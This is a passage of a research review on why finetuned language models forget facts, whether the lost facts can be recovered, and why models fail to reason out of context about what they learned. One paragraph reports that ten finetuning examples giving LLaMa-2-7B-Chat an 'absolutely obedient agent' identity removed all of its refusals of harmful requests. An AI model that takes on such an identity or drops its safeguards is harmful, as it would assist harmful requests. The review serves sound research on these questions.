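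Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with finetuning on a fixed set of answers, training a small Qwen model each way on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. At similar performance on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all its earlier abilities, while the finetuned one lost some of them. This may be because reinforcement learning was "on-policy", meaning that the model trained on its own answers. On-policy training strengthens answers that the model already gives fairly often, whereas answers written elsewhere may be ones it would almost never have given.

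Reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary finetuning in that it penalises wrong answers. To separate the two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers, and it caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that used fixed data and penalised wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary finetuning. For the image network, they could work out which correct labels required the smallest change, and ordinary finetuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of answers therefore matters more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a large shift on the new task disrupts old ones, and they did not test the largest models.

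Invented facts are a hard case for this approach. Before training, a model gives the string 8219acf2 almost no probability as an answer, so learning the fact requires a large shift in the model's output distribution. On-policy training would hardly work, because the model would almost never produce the right answer and be rewarded for it.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also limits change, by restricting its form. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices P and Q, so that the model uses W + PQ. The output stays the same for any input x with Qx = 0, which covers many directions, but LoRA does not limit how much the output changes for other inputs.

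Results for LoRA are mixed. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a version with LoRA kept 57.8% of the key-value pairs after finetuning on factual data, compared with 17.8% for ordinary finetuning on the same datasets. But when Marek and colleagues finetuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary finetuning. Much probably depends on the directions in which the weights can still move. *PLATE* (2026) proposes choosing directions in which the old loss does not curve steeply, like the harmless direction in the two-weight example.

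Forgetting is unavoidable when a model has no spare capacity. Two weights can satisfy facts A and B, but not also the third fact, that (1, −1) should give 4. Marek and colleagues show the same limit in small language models, whose capacity they put at roughly two to four bits per weight. They trained a model with six million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, then finetuned it on Spanish while penalising changes to what it had learned. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without such a loss.

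Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain Chen and colleagues' results. A random value of eight letters and digits carries fewer than 50 bits, so 2,000 of them carry fewer than 100,000 bits. At Marek's rate, eight billion weights could hold at least 16 billion bits. Mixing in extra text also improved recall, which would be surprising if the model had been full.

### Why widely used pipelines forget less

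Commercial language models go through several stages of training after pretraining. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after such stages and found far less forgetting than earlier studies had suggested.

They counted individual questions that went from right to wrong, because an average can hide losses. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly both before and after training, but ten right answers have become wrong and ten wrong ones right. The average shows no change, whereas their count shows 10% forgetting. They then subtract the share that lucky guesses would produce. For questions with k options and accuracies a before and a′ after, this is

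(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′).

The first factor estimates how many questions the model got right by guessing, and the second estimates how often it would miss them the next time. In the example, the correction is about 1.3 percentage points, which leaves 8.7% forgetting.

By this measure, training a general model to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting, with higher losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training it on worked reasoning caused similar forgetting but often greatly improved its mathematics and logic. Larger models generally forgot less. But some models forgot a great deal, including a group trained on a narrow set of programming problems. Part of that group's measured loss came from answer format, because the models gave numbers where the test required letters or buried their answers in code.

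Harmon and colleagues also found little difference between reinforcement learning and ordinary finetuning, which seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues. But Harmon's group compared finished models with different training data and histories, while Shenfeld's group used the same prompts for both methods and compared models that did equally well on the new task. Those controls make Shenfeld's study better evidence about the methods themselves, though Harmon's survey better shows the results of developers' choices in practice.

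The age of the knowledge can't fully explain the low rates of forgetting in real pipelines. A model meets a well-known fact in many contexts during pretraining, and may store it more robustly than something it learned from a single sentence. But the finetuning by Chen and colleagues damaged old knowledge too. After training on one of the second datasets, Llama correctly recalled between 7% and 57% of the tested facts it had known before any finetuning.

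Chen and colleagues deliberately overfitted the models on 2,000 narrow examples to cause as much forgetting as possible. They note that non-factual data would have caused much less forgetting without this overfitting. Developers typically use larger and more varied datasets, some of which act as replay. They are also unlikely to release a model that has visibly lost its general knowledge, so the surveyed models are skewed towards those that forgot less.

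The studies also tested the models differently. Harmon and colleagues let the models reason in writing before answering multiple-choice questions, so a model only had to recognise the right answer. Chen and colleagues required the exact string, so a correct answer in a different style counted as a lost fact. Their finetuned models scored between 17.5% and 19% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Scores below chance suggest that the models often failed to answer in the required form, and some of the forgetting measured on the other tests may have had the same cause.

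The Axolotl experiment falls between the two kinds of study. Its facts were invented and its later training was narrow, but the model had seen many paraphrases of each description and the later rounds were short. Forgetting is therefore a plausible reason why the model's use of the name fell, though none of these studies is enough to predict how much GPT-4o would have forgotten.

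## Whether a forgotten fact is erased or only out of reach

Wrong answers alone can't show whether later training has erased a fact or only put it out of reach. In their study with the invented metal Zorvathine, O'Neill and colleagues therefore measured three things in the same models: whether a model could state an earlier fact, whether it could use that fact, and whether any trace of the fact remained when it could do neither.

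### Twenty facts, written one at a time

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on twenty invented facts in turn. Each fact had its own LoRA update, which was merged into the weights before training on the next fact began. Most of the facts contradict ordinary knowledge, so the model could rarely guess the answers. Under the more generous of two grading schemes, the model got 4% of the questions right before this training, and 91% when the prompt included the relevant fact.

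The researchers compared two kinds of training data. Repeated statements gave the model the same sentence over and over in two fixed formats. Varied examples gave it 24 different texts about each fact: rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a concrete situation, and contrasts with the ordinary rule that the fact contradicts. The tests used five types of question, and none of the test questions had appeared in training. For the fact that Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, they were:

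| Type | What the question asks | Strictly correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How Zorvathine changes phase | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C | It melts |
| Application | How to make solid Zorvathine liquid | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a Zorvathine vessel stays solid while holding liquid nitrogen | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How it responds to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal | It would melt |

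Strict grading accepts only the conclusion the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that just states the relevant fact, such as the melting point when the question is about the vessel. The gap between the two scores measures how often a model can state a fact but not use it.

Immediately after training on a fact, the gap was 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 points with varied examples. Repeating the statements for 192 training steps instead of 24 did little to help the model answer the application, composition and counterfactual questions more consistently. But training for 192 steps on 24 different recall and paraphrase prompts shrank the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, although none of the prompts showed the fact in use.

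As with GPT-4o and the name Axolotl, some failures after later training may therefore have been there from the start.

### Later facts decide how much survives

After finetuning on the twentieth fact, O'Neill and colleagues retested the first nineteen, leaving out the counterfactual questions. Strict accuracy was 1% after training on repeated statements of each fact and 46% after training on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

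These runs used the same kind of data for all twenty facts, so they can't show whether the varied examples made the early facts more durable or the later training less destructive. To find out, the researchers trained a model on one original fact and then on ten later ones, and varied the two kinds of data independently. They did this for 24 original facts, with three runs each. Strict accuracy on the original fact was then:

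| Data for the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised the average from 8.4% to 46.0%, a gain of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Varied examples made a new fact easier to use but did not protect it from later finetuning. Switching the original fact to varied examples had no clear effect on the average (a change of −2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1).

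The size of the updates may explain part of the 37.6 points. O'Neill and colleagues note that 24 steps on one sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on different texts. They add that this could itself cause more forgetting and that they did not control for it. Comparing updates of equal size would show how much the variety of the texts itself contributes.

One experiment tested whether the updates interfered because they used overlapping directions in the weights. The average overlap was only 0.0076 on a scale where 1 means identical directions, so there was little to remove. A penalty that pushed each new LoRA update away from the earlier ones reduced it to 0.0029. Accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit.

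Accuracy on the earlier facts also depended on how the model learned from the varied prompts. In distillation, a student model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher, which here had the fact in its prompt. Accuracy was 13% when the student trained on the teacher's answers and rose to 27% or 31% when it trained on its own, depending on how the researchers measured the mismatch between the two models' probabilities. This agrees with the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, causes less forgetting. Direct training on the varied examples still did better than either kind of distillation.

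### A trace without an answer

To look for facts that the models could no longer use, O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence stating each fact. If ℓ₀ is its value in the original model, ℓ_w its value just after training on the fact, and ℓ its value now, the remaining trace is

(ℓ − ℓ₀) / (ℓ_w − ℓ₀).

The trace is 100% immediately after training on the fact and 0% when the sentence is no more likely than it was originally. Models trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact in 54 cases out of at most 60, counting each fact in each of three runs as a separate case. The median trace in these 54 cases was 69%. For example, if training had raised the log-probability of a sentence by 10, a gain of 6.9 would remain, making the sentence about 1,000 times as likely as in the original model but only about one twentieth as likely as just after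 training. Models trained on varied examples failed every question about a fact in only three cases.

Of the 327 incorrect answers in the 54 cases, 225 (68.8%) contained content from a fact that came later in the sequence than the one asked about. The paper's main text attributes this content to the newest fact, but the appendix, which gives the counts, refers only to later facts. The counts therefore don't show that the content came from the newest fact.

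Intrusion could result from either loss of access or erasure. The old fact may still be present, with the model producing a newer one instead. Or the model may have lost the right answer and produce another sentence because it has just trained heavily on it. The likelihood trace is therefore the more important evidence, but O'Neill and colleagues call it indirect. It rests on one sentence per fact, and they did not show that anything could restore the correct answers.

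General damage might also explain some of the failures. After twenty rounds with varied examples, the model's accuracy on a mixed set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. It could still use most facts given in the prompt. Its strict accuracy on this task fell from 83.3% to 73.9% with new invented facts, and was 77.4% with the twenty facts it had trained on. But the researchers ran these checks on models trained on varied examples, and nearly all the complete failures occurred in models trained on repeated statements, so the checks don't show how much the failing models could still do.

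### Recovering old answers

Recovering a forgotten fact is stronger evidence that it was only out of reach than a likelihood trace is, provided the recovery method does not supply the answer. Zheng and colleagues designed such a test with 200,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions and answers about the same 100,000. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

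The researchers then took checkpoints from this training, retrained each one for a single pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps recovered almost completely, and one from the end of training still reached 96%. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so the weights must have held them. The comparison may understate the recovery, because the retrained checkpoints had to produce the whole answer exactly, whereas the 10% figure only required the first token to be right.

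This is strong evidence for loss of access, but the model had more exposure to these facts than it would to most finetuning data. It learned them during 80,000 steps of pretraining and saw them again as questions. GPT-4o saw each description of Axolotl once, so its memory of them may have been more fragile.

Zheng and colleagues also found that part of the loss was avoidable. Freezing the lower layers during the later training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. They trace the drop to the first 150 steps of the later training, which undo the model's alignment with the old task.

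A similar effect can occur with trained behaviour. When the researchers trained LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies because the ten refusals demonstrate the behaviour they restore, but so few examples seem unlikely to have taught it from scratch.

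### Mistaking one task for another

Changing the prompt can sometimes recover an ability without any retraining. In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that finetuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt, so it favours its newest abilities even when the old ones are intact. In O'Neill and colleagues' summary of the evidence, the old behaviour returned when prompts looked less like the finetuning data. However, Sun, Yang and colleagues point out in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) that the hypothesis had support only from synthetic data and small models.

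The idea can be written as a sum over the tasks t that the model might take the prompt to be about:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_t P(answer | t) × P(t | prompt).

Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time when it recognises the task and never when it doesn't. If finetuning lowers the chance that it recognises the task from 95% to 10%, its accuracy falls from about 86% to 9%, although its ability to do the task has not changed.

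Sun and colleagues give an example of such a mistake. They tested a model on a task it had learned earlier, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was "entailment", but the model output "Health and Wellness", a label from a later task, sorting questions by topic.

They call this kind of failure pseudo-forgetting and tried two ways of reversing it. In the first, they gave the model the start of a correct written explanation and let it continue. Llama2-13B regained its earlier accuracy with 30% of the explanation on one of the entailment tasks and 40% on another. Smaller models needed more, up to 80%. But Sun and colleagues found that only the first 20% of an explanation contained no information about the answer. With a longer opening, the model may have been following the solution it was given. At 20%, the larger models recovered only some of their lost accuracy.

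The second test added a string of meaningless text to each question. It used 100 questions per task, all of which the model had answered correctly before the later training and incorrectly afterwards. An automatic search looked for a string that made the model more likely to produce either the correct answer or the first fifth of a correct explanation. With the string added, the model answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

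That result is less conclusive than it looks, because the search found a separate string for each question and used the correct answer, or part of an explanation leading to it, as its target. A string that looks meaningless to a reader may still push the model towards one label, especially when there are only a few labels. Searching equally hard for strings that produce wrong labels would show how much of the success came from the search. One fixed string that worked on new questions would be better evidence, because it could not contain their answers.

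### Reversing changes in the weights

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, ran a test of that kind on the weights instead of the prompt. They studied ROME and MEMIT, two knowledge-editing methods that replace a fact by directly changing weights in one or a few layers. For instance, an edit might make a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium.

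The researchers trained a single mask, which sets a chosen subset of the edited weights to zero, to reverse many edits at once, then tested it on edits not used in its training. With ROME, the mask made the original answer more probable than the edited one in 82% of these new cases for GPT-2 XL, 79% for LLaMA-3.2 and 68% for Qwen2.5. With MEMIT, the figures were 74%, 78% and 70%. Without the mask, the original answer was more probable in at most 7.2% of cases.

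Damaging the edit might by itself make the old answer more probable than the new one, so a stricter measure is how often the masked model's top prediction matches the original model's. The two matched in 60% to 78% of the new cases. The mask had not been trained on these facts, so the original answers must have come from the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits write an unusually strong signal, which later layers attend to at the expense of the original fact.

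ROME and MEMIT leave most layers unchanged, and the facts they replace usually come from pretraining, so other parts of the model may still store them. The result shows that a model can retain a fact while confidently giving a wrong answer, but several rounds of ordinary finetuning could change many more of the places where the model stores that fact.

Palit and colleagues found a similar separation in ordinary finetuning. They trained a model from scratch on two sets of invented biographies, then trained it only on biographies of new people. The new people's details, such as cities and employers, came from the same pool as those in the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. Since the old facts never reappeared in training, the ones the model recovered must have survived the collapse.

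To explain this, the researchers built a minimal model in which each fact i has a key

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is common to all facts, eᵢ is specific to one, and α sets how much the keys share. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state hᵢ. Training on new facts then moves the hidden state of an old fact a at approximately the rate

dhₐ/dt = −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' hidden states. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on a, so all the old facts move together.

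Suppose the model scores possible hometowns for one person, giving Boston 5, Chicago 3, and Lyon, which belongs to the other pool of answers, 2. If the shared change adds 4 to every answer in Lyon's pool, Lyon becomes the top answer with 6. The model now gets the hometown wrong, but it still ranks Boston above Chicago, and subtracting the shared change makes Boston the top answer again. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the scores in their trained model, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

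The recovery during training depends on normalisation, which keeps hidden states at a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a larger shared part means a smaller part that distinguishes one fact from another. This helps the model at first, because the distinguishing parts of the new facts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared part interferes with them, and training shrinks it again. Meanwhile, changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the lasting decline.

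Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights. When they finetuned it on invented people with randomly assigned cities and employers, its recall of old facts again collapsed, recovered and then declined. When they used real products and their manufacturers, its recall never recovered during training. They suggest that the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared movement remains useful and training does not undo it.

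In both cases, Palit and colleagues could restore most of the old facts by removing the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned these, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new ones, so the edit did more than undo some of the training. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways too.

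The Axolotl training may resemble the products case. Every answer in the vowel rounds favours words that begin with vowels, so a shared shift towards such words would stay useful throughout. If GPT-4o behaves like the smaller model, it could lose access to other content and not regain it as training continues, though this is a large extrapolation.

Even deliberate erasure can be incomplete. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes networks that recovered an erased logical clause after finetuning on unrelated clauses. The weights moved along the same line as they had during the erasure, which suggests that the new training partly reversed the erasure rather than just disturbing the weights at random.

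### How long a loss stays reversible

Fast relearning is the oldest sign that forgotten material has survived, and researchers call the time it saves "savings". If a network new to some material takes 1,000 training steps to reach a given accuracy, and a network that once knew the material takes 200, the savings are 80%. *Lost but not erased* (2026) measures savings in speech models by retraining them on an earlier language, testing them every 100 steps, and estimating when each one reaches a set accuracy. The two networks being compared need otherwise similar training, because general familiarity with the task also speeds up learning.

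Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, used relearning to track how forgetting progresses. They trained a small model on English and French and then finetuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after about that point. If the researchers reintroduced French before the representations deteriorated, the model recovered it immediately. If they waited until later, it relearned French much less readily. They found a similar pattern with English and Turkish, which have less in common.

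The researchers examined the two stages more closely using an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into several interchangeable sequences, much as one idea can be worded in several ways. They trained a model on the full grammar, then deleted half of the expansions and continued training on text that used only the rest. The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when one appeared in its input, the model still treated it as equivalent to the permitted ones and predicted the continuation correctly. It lost this ability only after many times more training.

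The two stages also respond differently to the learning rate η. If every step pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the steps vary randomly in direction, they partly cancel, and the weight moves about η√t. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. In the experiments, the time to lose the old behaviour scaled as 1/η, and the time to lose the representations scaled as 1/η². This suggests that consistent pressure from the new data suppresses the behaviour, while accumulated noise slowly destroys the representations that support it.

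After several rounds of finetuning, the number of steps and the learning rate may therefore determine whether recovery is still possible. The evidence so far concerns languages and grammatical rules more than individual facts, and when the researchers finetuned larger code models on formatting styles, they saw the two timescales separate only in limited cases. We can't tell from these results which timescale applies to the 350 updates in the Axolotl experiment, because the 100-step boundary comes from one small model at one learning rate.

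### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A genuine trace inside a model may also not show whether a particular fact survives. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about famous people in six rounds, each covering different people. They replaced each person's name with a random string. After the last round, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, to tell names from different rounds apart.

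The probes distinguished first-round names from last-round names with about 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The result held for names the probes had not been trained on and for a type of question absent from the finetuning. After 30 more passes through the mixed data from all six rounds, accuracy was still about 63%.

However, the probe only distinguishes "early" from "late", and this label is the same for every person in a round, whatever their birth date or occupation. A model could lose all of those birth dates and occupations and still carry enough information for the probe to succeed.

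In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in both rounds but asked different questions in each, so recognising a name no longer revealed the round. The probes identified which round contained a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and this signal disappeared completely after mixed training. Even where the signal exists, it reflects when the model saw a question and need not contain the answer.

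The likelihood trace that O'Neill and colleagues measured is closer to the fact, because their test sentence states it. But the log-probability of a sentence is a sum over its tokens:

log P(sentence) = Σⱼ log P(tokenⱼ | earlier tokens).

Part of the gain may come from the unusual name or the style of the sentence, and later training on similar sentences could help maintain it. Comparing the true sentence with a false one about the same metal, such as "Zorvathine melts above 40 °C," would largely cancel these effects. If the model still favoured the true sentence more than it did before training, the trace would include information about what Zorvathine does, not only its name.

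## How out-of-context inference fails while the facts are intact

A model can state what it has learned and still be unable to use it, as with the facts about Zorvathine, even before any later finetuning could have caused forgetting. The step that fails differs between tasks.

### Two early successes

Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, each with its own task. Besides Pangolin and Albatross, the chatbots included Aardvark, which answers with a country's international calling code, and Raccoon, which answers with the opposite of an adjective. The training data contained no examples of these tasks. Each test prompt named a chatbot and asked it a question, and an answer counted as correct if it carried out that chatbot's task.

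When the training data repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. With 300 paraphrases instead of 300 copies, the largest version of GPT-3 reached 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots' tasks did not help unless the descriptions also varied.

*Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes a more extreme case. Models trained on biographies of invented people predicted the memorised details with over 99% accuracy. They then learned to answer questions about half of these people but got almost every question about the other half wrong. Varying the wording of the biographies made the details easier for the models to use.

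In the *Connecting the Dots* experiment where a model worked out that "City 50337" was Paris, the training data covered five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each city. The researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised. They trained ten GPT-3.5 models, which gave the right city 56% of the time on average. When the models had to choose between a typical food of the hidden city and foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%.

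The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, without finetuning, and GPT-3.5 essentially failed. They conclude that the finetuned models probably work out the city during training, rather than recalling the distances when asked about it.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. Later work also makes the successes look narrower. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found that even GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts it had learned separately. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that some apparent reasoning may be little more than a push towards a concept the model already had.

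### Facts that work in only one direction

A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences began with the name, such as one introducing Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". Others began with the description, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." Each set contained 30 facts in 30 paraphrases, and the paraphrases kept the original order. The largest model's accuracy was:

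| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Out-of-context inference fails at the retrieval step. Training on a sentence that gives a name and then a description makes the description more probable after the name, but it doesn't make the name more probable after the description. When researchers gave the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training data. A likelihood test in that direction would therefore not detect the fact, and could lead a researcher to conclude that the model had lost a fact it can still state when given the name.

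The models can easily reverse such a sentence when it appears in the prompt, so they don't lack the logic. The training objective seems to matter more. Models like GPT-3 and Llama learn to predict each token from the ones before it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%, and that a new finetuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved performance on reversed questions by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact.

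The reversal curse would block abduction completely if the descriptions always put the name first. Imran's data included questions in both directions, so the curse can't fully explain GPT-4o's trouble with Axolotl.

### Two facts that the model can't combine

Balesni and colleagues tested whether models could combine facts learned from separate documents. They invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (an invented city). A model has to combine these two facts to answer where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question with its answer, to teach the models this kind of reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 paraphrases.

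Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in this way. All four could state the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two open models also assigned the right answer about the same probability as an answer taken at random from another question.

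The order of the layers could explain some failures, but not a complete failure. A model processes a prompt through its layers in sequence, so if it retrieves the first fact in layer 20, it can't then use a second fact stored in layer 10. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, though, about half the pairs would still be in a usable order. The researchers forced the right order in Llama 3 by training the first kind of fact only in layers 0–12 and the second only in layers 12–24, but the model still failed. It also failed when they added a training signal that rewarded it for representing the intermediate person, Hay, partway through its computation.

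The same model did better than chance when the two facts appeared in one training document. It also succeeded when the prompt contained both facts, even among ten unrelated sets. With a shared document, the model may not need the middle step, since it can learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ".

Models can also fail to combine an invented fact with one from pretraining, even when they can recall both. After finetuning on statements like "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala," Llama 3 was asked questions such as who created that person's favourite language. It recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have answered about 64% of the combined questions correctly, but it answered only about 20% correctly.

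Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failure occurs because the middle term has two roles. Training on the first fact teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on the second teaches it to use "Hay" as an input, and these roles may need different internal representations. Writing out the steps solves the problem because the model's output then becomes part of its input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies that found a similar gap inside models, which often retrieved the middle term correctly but did not use it in later layers. Balesni and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for the success with one old fact and one new one, which they found surprising and did not explain.

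The harder version of the chatbot test, with only the company in the prompt, also required two new facts. Accuracy across all seven chatbots was at most 9%, but GPT-3 answered in German on most questions with one version of the prompt. Balesni and colleagues consider this evidence inconclusive because performance varied so much between tasks. Perhaps a familiar behaviour like answering in German is easier to trigger than an arbitrary place name.

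Familiarity may also help explain why GPT-4o gave the right name after German answers but not after vowel-heavy ones in Imran's first experiment. GPT-4o could already write German, so only the link between German and the name was new.

### Smaller models recall more than they can use

Small models can recall a description well but act on it poorly. In the chatbot experiments by Berglund and colleagues, even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions about as well as possible, including in response to prompts they had not been trained on. The ability to act on the descriptions improved much more with model size. But the smaller models also did worse than the larger ones when the description was in the prompt, so their poor performance was partly due to difficulty with the tasks themselves.

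*Connecting the Dots* compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 drew better inferences on all of them. On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at the training task, so its advantage there did not come from learning the data more accurately. OpenAI has not published enough about the two models to show that size was the reason.

The same uncertainty affects Imran's comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini. Balesni and colleagues found that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4o mini at combining the new facts in writing, and they suspect that OpenAI's finetuning service makes new knowledge generalise less well in the larger model. A difference between the two models after finetuning may therefore come partly from the service.

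### Why abduction is harder than deduction

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* copies selected weights from a finetuned model into the original one to trace how finetuned models retrieve facts. It identifies two routes. The model can add information about an entity while it processes the name, for instance "Zendaya", or it can recall the information at the last token before the answer. Sometimes either route is enough, and sometimes the model needs both. The first route requires a name in the prompt, which is present in deduction but not in abduction.

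A missing name also makes learning harder. In one task from *Connecting the Dots*, the training examples came from two hidden arithmetic functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, with no name for either function or for the pair. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but they were poor at picking out the right pair of functions, though better than the baseline.

Even with perfect retrieval, abduction requires more information. Suppose a model has learned about two invented chatbots that tend to be brief. Heron keeps 90% of its replies under ten words and Ibis keeps 60% of them under ten words, while an ordinary assistant does so 20% of the time. The model reads some earlier replies, presented as its own, and has to work out which assistant it is. It starts by giving Heron and Ibis a probability of 5% each and the ordinary assistant 90%. After observing replies x, the probability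 of Heron is

P(Heron | x) = P(x | Heron) P(Heron) / Σ_c P(x | c) P(c),

where the sum covers all three candidates. After one short reply, this is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.045 / 0.255 ≈ 17.6%.

If each reply is independent of the others, further short replies give:

| Short replies seen | Heron | Ibis | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
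| 1 | 17.6% | 11.8% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 66.9% | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 91.7% | 8.1% | 0.2% |

After one reply, Heron already meets both of Imran's conditions, since it is more probable than its rival and more probable than before. But the ordinary assistant is still the best single guess, so a model that rarely names the persona may be reasoning correctly from weak evidence.

A model told that it is Heron needs to know only that Heron is usually brief. To infer that it is Heron, it has to know how often each candidate is brief and how likely each was at the start. If it forgets the exact figures and treats both Heron and Ibis as brief 75% of the time, the probability of Heron after three short replies is 42.7% instead of 66.9%, and more short replies won't help it tell the two apart. Forgetting a detail can therefore ruin the inference even when the model still correctly recalls that Heron is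 brief.

The example has only three candidates. A real model must divide probability among many more, including a user who asked for short answers, and each of them lowers the probability of Heron.

### How training order changes what a model can infer

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) attribute out-of-context reasoning to three groups of model components. After finetuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Informative components store the link from John Doe to Tokyo. Upstream components process the question so that it activates this link, and downstream components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Finetuning has to change only the informative components, because the model learned the others in pretraining.

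The place where a model stores a fact affects which conclusions it can draw. Feng and colleagues froze some layers of the open model OLMo-7b during finetuning and then ranked the possible answers by probability, with 0 as the top rank. In one dataset, the new fact came first in the chain, as with John Doe and Tokyo. In the other it came second: the model learned the name of Tokyo's mayor and had to name the mayor of the city with a certain temple. The correct answers had these average ranks:

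| Layers frozen | Recall of the new fact | Conclusion with the new fact first | Conclusion with the new fact second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no learning) | 9.1–9.2 | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model recalled the facts perfectly whenever it could learn at all, but freezing the early layers impaired one kind of inference and freezing the late layers impaired the other. These results suggest that freezing the early layers in later training, which Zheng and colleagues had done to reduce forgetting, may leave the model able to recall the newer facts but unable to use them as the first step of an inference.

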